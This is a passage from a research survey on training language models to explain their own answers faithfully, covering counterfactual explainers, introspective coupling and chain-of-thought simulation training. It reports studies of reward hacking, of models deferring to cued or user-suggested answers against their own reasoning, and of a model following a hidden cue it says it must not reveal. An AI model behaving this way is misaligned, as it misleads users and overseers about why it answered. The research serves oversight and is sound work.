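If the target model had answered A both times, the sentence to learn would be "The output would remain unchanged from Answer: A." The explainer receives everything except the last row. It has to predict both of the target model's answers from this text, without writing out any reasoning first.

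Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\bigl[\log p(e\mid q)\bigr]$$

where $q$ is the text in the first four rows, $e$ is the sentence to learn, and $p(e\mid q)$ is the probability that the explainer assigns to that sentence. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

Deleting a single hint and rerunning the target model shows the hint's effect as easily as asking an explainer would. Training an explainer becomes useful if it can also answer questions that take more work to check, or if it keeps giving correct answers after the target model changes.

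### Two forerunners

Causal proxy models, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn from pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as the edited restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*. The proxy is a second classifier trained to match the target model's output on the original review. It also learns to predict the target model's output on the edited review when given the original and told which concept to change. For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a proxy told to make the service good should predict the target model's rating of the version with a friendly waiter. The explanation is numerical rather than written, and consists of the difference between the output probabilities for the original and edited reviews.

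Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, used counterfactuals to train a classifier that highlights words. In this kind of classifier, a selector picks out some of the words, called the rationale, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. *CREST* first makes an edited text much as MiCE does, except that a trained selector chooses the words to replace, which avoids MiCE's slow search. It then trains a new classifier on the original and the edited text together:

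$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_f+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_c+\lambda\bigl(\lVert z-z^{*}\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde z-\tilde z^{*}\rVert^2\bigr)$$

The losses $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ measure errors in the labels for the original and the edited text. The vectors $z$ and $\tilde z$ mark the words the new selector picks in each text. The vector $z^{*}$ marks the words the editor had to replace, and $\tilde z^{*}$ marks the words it wrote instead. The last term therefore trains the selector to pick words whose replacement can change the label.

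Treviso and colleagues tested the highlights by replacing the selected words with ones suited to another label and counting how often the classifier's label changed. The rate rose from 81.2% to 86.4% on film reviews, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 1.6 points across runs, but only from 70.0% to 70.7% on natural language inference. The test uses the same kind of edit as the training, so it doesn't show whether the highlights would help a reader predict the classifier's response to other changes.

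### Three kinds of question about a model

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to answer questions about a target model's internal representations. The table lists all three kinds of question.

| Question | Source of the label | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of text activate a given direction in the representations? | Existing descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public database | "City names" |
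| How does the output change if someone replaces part of the representation? | The target model's output after the replacement | With a vector from "Rome is the capital of", the output for "Paris is the capital of" changes to "Italy". |
| How would the answer change without the hint? | The target model's answers with and without the hint | The answer would change to C. |

The directions in the first row are features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each representation into many parts, few of which are active at once. The explainer receives the direction as a vector, in a position that would normally hold a word's vector. Each feature's label describes when the feature is active, whereas the other two kinds of label record counterfactual behaviour.

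Li and colleagues made 12,642 training examples per target model for the questions about hints. In the feature-description task, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score at explaining its own features with just 1,024 examples per layer, or 0.8% of the available features. Qwen 3 8B, trained on the same examples about Llama, reached only 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

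### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) studied whether models can predict properties of their own outputs, and argued that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. One can test for this access by training two explainers, a copy of the target model and a different model, on the same labels about the target. If the copy does better, its advantage does not come from the training data. But the copy may simply be the more capable model, so one should repeat the test with the other model as the target.

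The table shows results for features of Llama 3.1 8B. A simulator reads each description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. The last column gives scores on the same test for complete representations, which the explainers had not seen in training.

| Explainer | New features | Complete representations |
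|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation layer starting from random values | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation layer trained in advance | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, outperforms the 70B model from the same family when the layer that translates its vectors for the larger model isn't trained in advance. Llama 3 8B does about as well as the target. Its representations are nearly the same, so it can interpret the target's vectors directly, while Qwen and the 70B model need the extra layer. The 70B model improved greatly, and lost its disadvantage, when Li and colleagues first trained this layer to match the two models' representations. The target's advantage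 therefore seems to come from having similar representations, which a close relative can also have.

The trained explainer also scored higher than the Neuronpedia descriptions of the same new features, which scored 43.3. Many of those descriptions are poor. For example, one feature is active on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia links it to computational terms, while the explainer correctly describes it as marking contrasts. An explainer can evidently learn a pattern that holds across its training labels without copying their individual mistakes.

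Li and colleagues used each model as both target and explainer for the two kinds of counterfactual question. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were exactly right about both whether the output changes and what the new output is.

| Question | Target model | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced representation | Qwen 3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
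| Replaced representation | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removed hint | Qwen 3 8B | 62.7 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.2 | 33.1 | 21.0 |

Each model explains the effects of replacing its own representations better than the other model does. But Qwen gets 59.9% of its own cases right even when the replacement vector is missing from its input, which is more than Llama gets with the vector. Most of Qwen's success therefore comes from the text of the question and what it has learned about its own usual answers.

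The results for hints are less clear. Qwen explains Llama much better than Llama explains itself, so Qwen is the better model to train for explaining Llama's answers. But Li and colleagues compare the results by explainer and point out that each model explains itself better than it explains the other. This is some evidence of a self-advantage, because if one target were easier, both explainers would do better on it. Later work on real conversations found no such advantage.

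Training did not help Llama explain its own answers more exactly. Untrained Llama repeated the hinted option 81.9% of the time, which is usually the right prediction when the hint makes no difference. Untrained Qwen had a different bias, predicting a change only 0.4% of the time, although removing the hint changed its answer in about two thirds of the test cases.

### Training on explanations of one word

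Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made training labels by finding the word with the most influence on each answer. They replaced every word in turn with a blank and measured the fall in the probability of the model's original label $\hat y$:

$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

Here $x_{-w}$ is the text $x$ with word $w$ blanked out. The word with the largest $I$ supplied explanations in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", labelled negative, these were:

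- naming the word: "hate"
- blanking it out: "I ___ waking up early."
- writing a counterfactual: "I love waking up early."

They trained two Tulu 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each training run used 50,000 explanations, along with 10,000 examples from the models' original training data to limit forgetting. To test an explanation, they edited the text as it described and checked whether the model's label changed. The table gives the share of the larger model's explanations that passed this test, before and after training on explanations in the same style and for the same task. It leaves out explanations that broke the instructions, for instance by changing more than one word.

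| Style | Sentiment of tweets | Natural language inference | Topics of news headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank out the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Write a counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

The 25.5% score for naming words in tweets may be close to the best possible, because blanking out the most influential word changed the original model's label in only 30.4% of a sample of tweets. In the rest, no single word was enough to change the label, so even a perfect explainer would have failed.

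Training in one style often improved the others. A model trained to name the important word in a tweet also became better at blanking it out and at writing counterfactuals. All three styles depend on finding the same word, which Doi and colleagues used to derive the labels. Transfer between classification tasks was less general. Learning to name words in tweets raised the score for naming words by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 on news, but the other two styles did not transfer reliably.

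A higher score may not come entirely from better explanations, because the training also changed the models' answers. The larger model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on inference and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news headlines after it learned to name words. Doi and colleagues consider this still adequate for the test. But if training made the model's labels less stable, removing any word would change more of them. Measuring how often blanking out a random word changes the label, before and after training, would help rule this out.

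### When the model changes and the labels stay the same

Training a model to explain itself creates a general problem when it also changes the model's behavior. The labels describe the model before training, but users will ask for explanations of the model after training. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the target as fixed, so even their "self-explaining" models were explaining an earlier copy of themselves.

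*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a trained model describes its current behavior or that of the original model. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, so the training label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the correct explanation is now that removing the hint would not change the answer. A model that has learned to reproduce its labels would still predict a change.

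Guo and colleagues trained models with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\bigl[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_M(y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first term is the same cross-entropy on explanations as before. The second penalises behavioural drift by comparing the probabilities that the original model $M_0$ and the current model $M$ assign to each answer $y$ given an ordinary input $x$. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, was 1 in the main experiments. The explanations $e$ describe $M_0$ throughout.

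The penalty reduces drift but does not eliminate it, so in some test cases the original and trained models behave differently and therefore need different explanations. The table shows how often Qwen 3 8B's explanations matched its current behaviour in those cases.

| Task | Cue | Explanation matches current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from MMLU | A hint that names an option | 79% |
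| Judging whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly | An instruction that refers to the writer in the third person | 82% |
| Refusing or answering a request | A description of the user's role, such as working with children | 63% |

The explanations usually matched the changed behaviour, even though no training label described it. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They use "introspection" only for explanations that match behaviour, and do not claim that the models are aware of their own processes. The skill depends on training, since the original model gave exactly correct explanations in only 14% to 18% of cases when prompted with a few examples.

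Another possible explanation for the result is that training made the model's behaviour simpler, and so easier for any explainer to predict. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the trained model exactly right in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 88% for the trained model itself. The trained model had also matched 78.5% of the original labels, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn than the old. On the exam questions, Guo and colleagues found that the explanations of four other models, including one with 32 billion parameters, also matched their current behaviour better than their original behaviour.

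### Why the penalty matters

Without the penalty, the result reversed, and the explanations described the original model better than the current one. The current model had also drifted much further. During training on the exam questions, its agreement with the original model's answers, both with and without the hint, fell to about 54%, whereas with the penalty it stayed near 86%. A small penalty was enough, as the explanations began to describe the current model better at a penalty weight of about 0.005.

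Guo and colleagues propose that the labels have to remain mostly true of the model during training. The model can then fit them by working out what it would answer without the cue and reporting that answer. When its behaviour changes, the reported answer changes too. If most of the labels become false, reporting its own answer no longer fits them, and the model has to learn separately how the original model behaved.

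An experiment tested this by replacing the fixed labels with new ones at every training step. A chosen share of the labels described the current model correctly, and the rest contained a random wrong answer. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations described the current model better than the original. At 60% or less, they described both models poorly. The current model's agreement with the original stayed at about 50% throughout, so the difference came from how often the labels matched the current model, not from how close that model stayed to the original.

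The 70% threshold applies to a particular setup. Guo and colleagues used five times the usual learning rate for this experiment, because at the usual rate even many wrong labels did little damage. Another of their experiments also suggests that the threshold is not general. They trained Qwen on labels from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while still penalising drift from Qwen's own behaviour. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples, yet Qwen's explanations described Qwen better than they described Llama. The share of explanations that were exactly right fell from 88% with Qwen's own labels to 69% with Llama's. Random label errors may do more harm than another model's consistent differences, or the lower learning rate may have protected Qwen from the wrong labels.

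Reusing labels from another model would save work, but it lowers accuracy. The trained model predicts its own behaviour better than that of Llama, the model it was trained to describe. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence for a stronger form of privileged access than in earlier work, since a model that only imitated its training data should have described Llama.

### Do answers and explanations share a computation?

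If a model works out its own answer in order to explain it, then changing the internal computation behind the answer should also change the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this by copying vectors between runs, a method called activation patching. They took two exam questions with the same hint, one where removing the hint would change the model's answer and one where it would not. They copied the vector at one layer and one word from the first question's run into the second's, and did the same in the runs where the model had to explain its answers. In each case they measured

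$$\mathrm{NLD}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's raw output score in the run with the copied vector, the run that received it, or the run that supplied it. If the score is 2 in the source run, −2 in the target run and −1 after patching, the value is $(-1+2)/(2+2)=0.25$, so the patch moved the output a quarter of the way towards the source.

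Across all layers and positions, the correlation between the effect on the answer and the effect on the explanation was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 for the model trained without it, and 0.20 for the original model. Some correlation could arise because the two kinds of run contain the same question, but the original model's low value shows that this explains only a small part of the 0.89.

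This evidence concerns the answer with the hint present. An explanation also has to predict the answer without the hint, and the evidence for that is weaker. Patches that moved the explanation from "unchanged" towards "changed" also tended to move the answer without the hint, but patches in the opposite direction showed no such relation. Guo and colleagues could not explain the difference. They note that this test is noisier, because the copied vectors came from parts of the text that the two prompts did not share.

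### Explaining behaviour learned later

Developers usually train a model on many things besides explanations, and each can change its behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations would still match its behaviour after such a change. They added exam-style questions about invented sciences to the training data, such as which label a "sorvian crystal specimen" receives. The model learned the answers to these questions but saw explanations only for real exam questions. It still explained its answers to the invented questions correctly in 90.5% of cases.

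It also explained 79.8% of its answers to new invented questions, for which it had seen neither answers nor explanations. This is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because knowledge of the world could not help. The questions have no right answers, and without the hint the model chose each of the four letters almost equally often. An explainer trained only on the real exam questions could predict those choices no better than chance.

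Explanations also kept up with changes in the model's behavior caused by more ordinary training data. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues added warm, empathetic replies, which are known to make models trained on them agree with users more. In others they added real conversations with chatbots, general web text, or blunt refusals of harmful requests. The explanations always described the resulting model better than the original, so developers might be able to ask a model about the side effects of its training without collecting new labels after each change. The extra training changed accuracy by two points or less on most general tests, but the model trained on refusals and web text lost about 5 points on school mathematics and 6.7 on a test of truthfulness.

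### Where the method fails

The method needs cases in which the cue changes the model's behaviour and cases in which it doesn't. In the refusal data, a description of the user almost never turned an answer into a refusal, so the explainer never learned to predict that outcome. A safety team would want to know about such rare changes, but collecting more examples helps only if the team can find inputs that cause these changes.

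Guo and colleagues also found results that do not fit their explanation of the coupling. At high learning rates the model's behaviour drifted far from the labels, which should have weakened the coupling, but the preference for current behaviour grew. Overall accuracy fell at the same time, so a larger preference did not mean better explanations. Another experiment used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The preference appeared only when this set was large enough, even though the model's behaviour drifted with smaller sets too. The coupling therefore depends on more than agreement between the labels and the model's behaviour.

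Each model in the study learned a single task with one type of cue and a fixed form of question. The experiments do not show whether a model trained to report the effect of hints on exam questions would also report that a user's job had influenced a refusal. They also do not show whether the explanations would stay accurate if a model learned to deceive, a possibility that Guo and colleagues leave open.

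## Rewarding reasoning that lets another model predict the answer

In the experiments with hints, a program could write the correct explanation, because running the target model with and without the hint shows whether removing it changes the answer. A program can't do this for a chain of thought, which may contain many facts and options, because nobody knows which steps led to the answer. Two chains worded very differently may also explain the same answer equally well. An experimenter can instead check whether a chain helps a simulator predict the target model's answer to another input, then reward the chains that do and leave the wording to the model. The experimenter can also recompute this reward as training changes the model, whereas fixed labels still describe the original model.

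### Two earlier methods that supplied the wording

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, trained a model to give answers that agree with its explanations. Suppose a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can. GPT-4 read such explanations and wrote related questions, such as "Can penguins fly?" Claude 2 then gave answers that agreed with the explanation, such as that penguins can fly because all birds can. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on these questions and answers. To test the model, a simulator used its explanations to predict its answers to related questions. After fine-tuning, the share of answers that matched the predictions rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four training datasets, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

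These training examples show what a consistent model would answer, which may differ from what this model answers. The model can therefore improve its score by changing its answers. One test question was whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *The Winter Soldier*. The model explained its answer by citing the two release years, both before and after training, but the explanation's consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the trained model answered the related questions differently. Such changes are good if the old answers were wrong, but a model can also become more consistent by giving wrong answers, such as that penguins can fly. Accuracy rose slightly on average, but when Llama 2 wrote its own training data for one dataset, accuracy fell by 5.4%.

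In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to admit when a cue had changed its answer, using a method called verbalisation fine-tuning. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on exam questions with and without a cue suggesting an answer. When the cue changed the answer and the chain of thought didn't admit it, they had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the chain from the run without the cue so that it gave the cue as its reason and ended in the suggested answer. They then fine-tuned Llama on these edited chains, using two kinds of cue. When cues of five other kinds changed its answer, the model admitted this 43% of the time, up from 8%.

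They then applied reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward that favoured wrong answers suggested by a cue. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. By the end, the model followed the cues almost every time and admitted it in 94% of cases. It followed a cue without admitting it in 6% of its responses, compared with 88% for a model that had not received the fine-tuning.

The 94% is hard to interpret, because a model that always claimed to follow the cue would have scored even higher. Turpin and colleagues therefore also measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model admits influence when the cue did influence it and how often it stays silent when the cue didn't, so guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy rose from 68% to a peak of 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model came to admit influence almost every time. The admissions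 also became less informative. Early ones mostly named both the suggested answer and the one the reasoning supported. Later ones mostly mentioned only a hint that the answer was C, so a reader can't tell from them what the model would have answered without the hint.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought for making the model's answer to a counterfactual input predictable. In one example, a woman posts that she ate the last doughnut although her husband had said he would have it in the morning, and the model is asked whether this was morally unacceptable. The target model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, answers "yes". When the user adds, "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?", it answers "no". Its chain of thought notes the user's opinion but justifies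 the answer by calling the offence minor, so a reader would wrongly expect the model to answer "no" without the user's opinion too.

The training has five steps.

1. Make counterfactual inputs. For one version of the training, a program adds a cue to a question, and the counterfactual input is the question without it. For the other, a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of a mixture of minerals.
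2. Run the target model on both inputs. It writes one chain of thought for each question with a cue, or 16 for each question in the second version.
3. Score each chain with a simulator. The simulator reads the original question, the chain and the answer, then predicts the target model's answer to the counterfactual input.
4. Rewrite chains that fail. An untrained copy of the target model sees both questions with their chains and answers, and writes a new chain that must end in the original answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce one from which the simulator predicts correctly.
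5. Train the target model to write the successful chains and avoid the failed ones. The process then returns to the second step, for up to six rounds.

The score in the third step is

$$F_{\text{with}}=\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_o,r_o,y_o,x_c)=y_c\bigr]$$

where $g$ is the simulator, $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ are the original question, reasoning and answer, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the counterfactual input and the target model's answer to it. The score is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, the simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning:

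$$F_{\text{without}}=\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_o,y_o,x_c)=y_c\bigr]$$

The reasoning helped the simulator if the first score is 1 and the second is 0, and misled it if the scores are reversed. Hase and Potts give both kinds of example a weight of 5 in training. In the doughnut case, a simulator that sees only the answer "no" will probably wrongly predict "no" for the question without the user's opinion. A simulator that also sees a rewritten chain describing the user's influence can predict correctly, so that chain gets the weight of 5.

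For a successful chain $r^{+}$ with answer $y^{+}$ and a failed chain $r^{-}$ with answer $y^{-}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-R\,\log p(r^{+},y^{+}\mid x)-\lambda R\,\log\bigl(1-p(r^{-},y^{-}\mid x)+\epsilon\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the weight and $p$ is the probability that the target model assigns to a chain and its answer. The first term falls as the successful chain becomes more likely, and the second falls as the failed chain becomes less likely. The number $\lambda$, set to 0.4, makes failed chains count for less, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero. Training with these weights and with failed chains worked better than training on successful chains alone with equal weights. That comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

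All the questions have two options, which makes the simulator's task easier. If a chain reveals that the model followed a cue, the answer without the cue must be the other option. With four options, the chain would also have to indicate which of the other three the model would have chosen. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) mention this restriction as a limit of the method in *Learning to Be Monitored*, and also train on numerical and open-ended answers.

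### Results with cues

Accuracy is a poor measure for cues, because most cues don't change the answer. The six cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed 16% of gpt-oss-120b's answers to MMLU questions, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right 84% of the time. They use the G-mean instead:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of changed answers for which the simulator predicts the change. Specificity is the share of unchanged answers for which it predicts no change. A simulator that never predicts a change has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0.

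On SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, training raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. With a specificity of 0.97, the G-mean rises from $\sqrt{0.12\times0.97}\approx0.34$ to $\sqrt{0.87\times0.97}\approx0.92$. Almost all of the improvement comes from the model making admissions it previously left out.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points across four datasets, and by 35 on MMLU. The simulator that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Without training, the best prompt, which described the simulation test to the model, raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

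The table shows other results. The first four rows are for a model trained only on MMLU questions.

| Target model | Test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | 51% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20b | ARC, science questions | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MedQA, medical exam questions | 25% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | ETHICS, everyday moral questions | 36% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU, new cues | 35% | 61% |
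| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, new cues | 35% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues for an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |

The largest Qwen3 model started no higher than the smallest but gained more from training. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Qwen3-30B did about as well as the 235B model, with more correct admissions and more false ones.

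Training clearly failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained and tested a model on the same four cues of this kind. It learned the training questions perfectly but improved by only 4 points on new ones. They suspect that language models handle negation badly. An auditor can't assume that a model trained to admit the influence of cues for an answer will also admit the influence of cues against it.

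Rewriting failed chains was much faster than reinforcement learning, in which the target model wrote eight chains per question and learned only from those. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% after two hours. Reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach that level, even with its best simulator setup. On new cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, while rewriting shortened it slightly to 133.

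Hase and Potts also report that their method gains 27 points on MMLU, compared with 5 for verbalisation fine-tuning. These points measure how well a simulator predicts the answer without the cue. Their method rewards this directly, so the comparison favours it.

### Results with other questions

When a language model wrote the counterfactual questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The target model's answers were also unusually hard to predict, since Hase and Potts kept the questions that it and the simulator answered differently. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

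Rewriting is harder for these questions. Even after ten attempts, it succeeds for at most 70% to 80% of chains, compared with almost all chains with a cue. A model also can't predict which of its many reasons the next question will test. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual one, so the chain had to describe beforehand how the model would respond to it. The model guessed which cue to discuss. For example, it might explain how it would treat a comment marking the correct answer when the next question contained a professor's opinion.

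They trained separate models for cues and for general questions, and found no transfer between the two. The gains on new cues and datasets are therefore not evidence that a model has learned to explain itself in general.

### The trained model still defers

After training, the model begins its chain of thought for the doughnut question by arguing that the woman was inconsiderate and saying that it would answer "yes". It then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and ends with "no". The simulator can now predict that the model would answer "yes" if the user hadn't given an opinion. But the model still gives the answer the user suggested, because the training rewards it for describing its deference accurately and doesn't penalise the deference.

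The same behaviour appears in a physics question about how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A comment marks "four times as much" as correct, with an instruction not to show this to the language model. In its chain of thought, the trained model works out that the pull would double and writes that the comment "seems wrong physically", but it chooses four times as much anyway. It also writes that it must not show the note. A user who sees only the final answer does not learn why it is wrong, as a reader of the chain would.

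The training can make a model follow cues more often. Reasoning usually helps the simulator only when a cue has changed the answer, so the examples with a weight of 5 are mostly cases in which the model followed the cue. Training on them teaches the model both to follow cues and to admit doing so. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in the larger models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

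### More predictable answers

A simulator can also become more accurate because the target model's answers have become easier to predict. This can happen because the loss trains the answers along with the reasoning. Hase and Potts guard against it by adding many of the counterfactual questions, with the target model's own answers, to the training data, and by checking whether the simulator also improves without the reasoning.

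On two of the four sets of general questions, everyday ethics and law, the simulator's accuracy improved both with and without the reasoning, so Hase and Potts attribute the gain to more consistent answers. With cues, accuracy without the reasoning stayed flat.

The check can miss changes that affect the answers and the reasoning together. Suppose training leads a model to write "All birds can fly" and to answer "yes" for penguins as well as sparrows. A simulator given the rule can now predict the answer for penguins, while one given only the answer for sparrows may still predict "no", so the reasoning would seem to have improved. Task accuracy usually changed by only 1 or 2 points, which makes a large shift of this kind unlikely, but comparing each answer before and after training would be a more direct test.

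Whether such a change is a fault depends on the purpose. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes the measure used by Hase and Potts as a form of self-consistency. A model can become self-consistent by changing its behaviour to match its explanations. That may suit a developer who wants a predictable product, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why the earlier model gave its answers.

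### Stock admissions

The trained chains resemble each other because the rewriting instructions prescribe their form. If the cue changed the answer, the rewriter writes an argument for the answer the model gives without the cue, then adds that the cue changed the answer. If the cue made no difference, the rewriter writes that the cue didn't influence the model. The target model may simply have learned these two formulas.

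Using the first formula every time would not earn a high score, because false alarms lower the G-mean. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) shows why this matters. It instructed models to acknowledge hints, and they acknowledged every real one in the main experiment, but in a further test they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. On SNLI, by contrast, the trained model led the simulator to predict a change in less than 3% of the cases where there was none. It had learned when to use each formula, even for questions it hadn't seen.

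The admission may still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Before training, the chain for the physics question only asserted that the marked option was correct, but after training the model solves the problem and then overrules its own solution. Training may have introduced this way of reaching the answer, rather than teaching the model to report what it was already doing. Because the chain comes before the answer, the words "I will defer" may also help cause the deference. One could test this by deleting the sentence from the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

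Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a simpler reward that needs no simulator. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question, and reward the model if its explanation mentions the insertion when it changed the answer, or omits it when it didn't. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan is being helpful. If inserting "secretly" makes the model answer that Jordan wants the credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy. After this training, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. They found no sign that the models had earned the reward by shortening their explanations or copying the question.

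One of their findings suggests that detecting an influence and reporting it are separate skills. Models fine-tuned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision also reached correlations above 0.66, but they still struggled to mention these insertions in their explanations. The reward for mentions taught them to do so. However, like the tests that search for a word, this reward does not depend on how the explanation uses the insertion, so Hase and Potts's reward is stricter in this respect.

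### Changes that the cue did not cause

The training treats a difference between two runs as the effect of the cue, but some answers change by chance. Two random samples from gpt-oss-120b on the same question without a cue disagreed 4% of the time. Where possible, Hase and Potts reduce this problem by having the model choose the most likely token at each step. When an answer still changes by chance, the reward can favour a false admission that the cue changed it.

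Fu and colleagues calculate how much this kind of uncertainty can distort a test of reasoning. Let $p_1$ be the rate of the suggested answer with a cue and $p_0$ its rate without one, and let $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$. Let $s$ be the share of suggested answers, in runs with the cue, for which a monitor reading the reasoning reports the cue's influence. The monitor's true detection rate $r_c$, among answers that the cue really caused, then lies between two bounds:

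$$\max\Bigl\{0,\frac{s+R-1}{R}\Bigr\}\le r_c\le\min\Bigl\{1,\frac{s}{R}\Bigr\}$$

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer in 50 of 100 runs with the cue and 20 of 100 without it. Then $R$ is 0.6, so the cue caused at least 30 of the 50 answers. If the monitor reports influence in 30 of the 50, it may have found all 30 that the cue caused, or it may have flagged the 20 that the model would have given anyway and only 10 of the others. The true detection rate could be from 33% to 100%.

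An earlier measure used only the upper bound, which can make training look more successful than it was. In one experiment by Fu and colleagues, a score based on the upper bound rose by 12 points after training, while the same score based on the lower bound fell by 6.

### Reasoning fitted to one simulator

A model could also learn phrases that one simulator interprets correctly and other readers do not. Hase and Potts ran their training with different simulators, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, and it worked with each, so the method doesn't depend on a single simulator. But they describe no test in which a different simulator, or a person, read a trained model's reasoning. The plain wording of the doughnut chain suggests that people would understand it. The risk is greater for general questions, where the useful part of a chain is less obvious.

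Training can appear to work if the explanations are tested only on a weak simulator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used another kind of training to teach models to explain unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, and tested the explanations on five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations made the weak simulators more accurate and the strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

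Fu and colleagues used several monitors to evaluate their trained models. Their three training methods generally made the influence of cues and other additions to the prompt easier to detect, but how much easier depended on the model and the monitor.

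## Finding causes in real conversations and using them for tests and training

Planted cues make convenient tests because the experimenter already knows what to remove. But users more often want to know why a model made a particular mistake, and anything in a long conversation could have caused it. Random edits rarely help find the cause, because most leave the behaviour unchanged and most of the others change it for an obvious reason. For example, replacing "France" with "Spain" in a question about a capital makes the model name a different city.

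In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues use AI agents to search for informative edits. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and runs experiments to find the cause. They use the results to test tools for explaining a model and to train models to predict their own behaviour.

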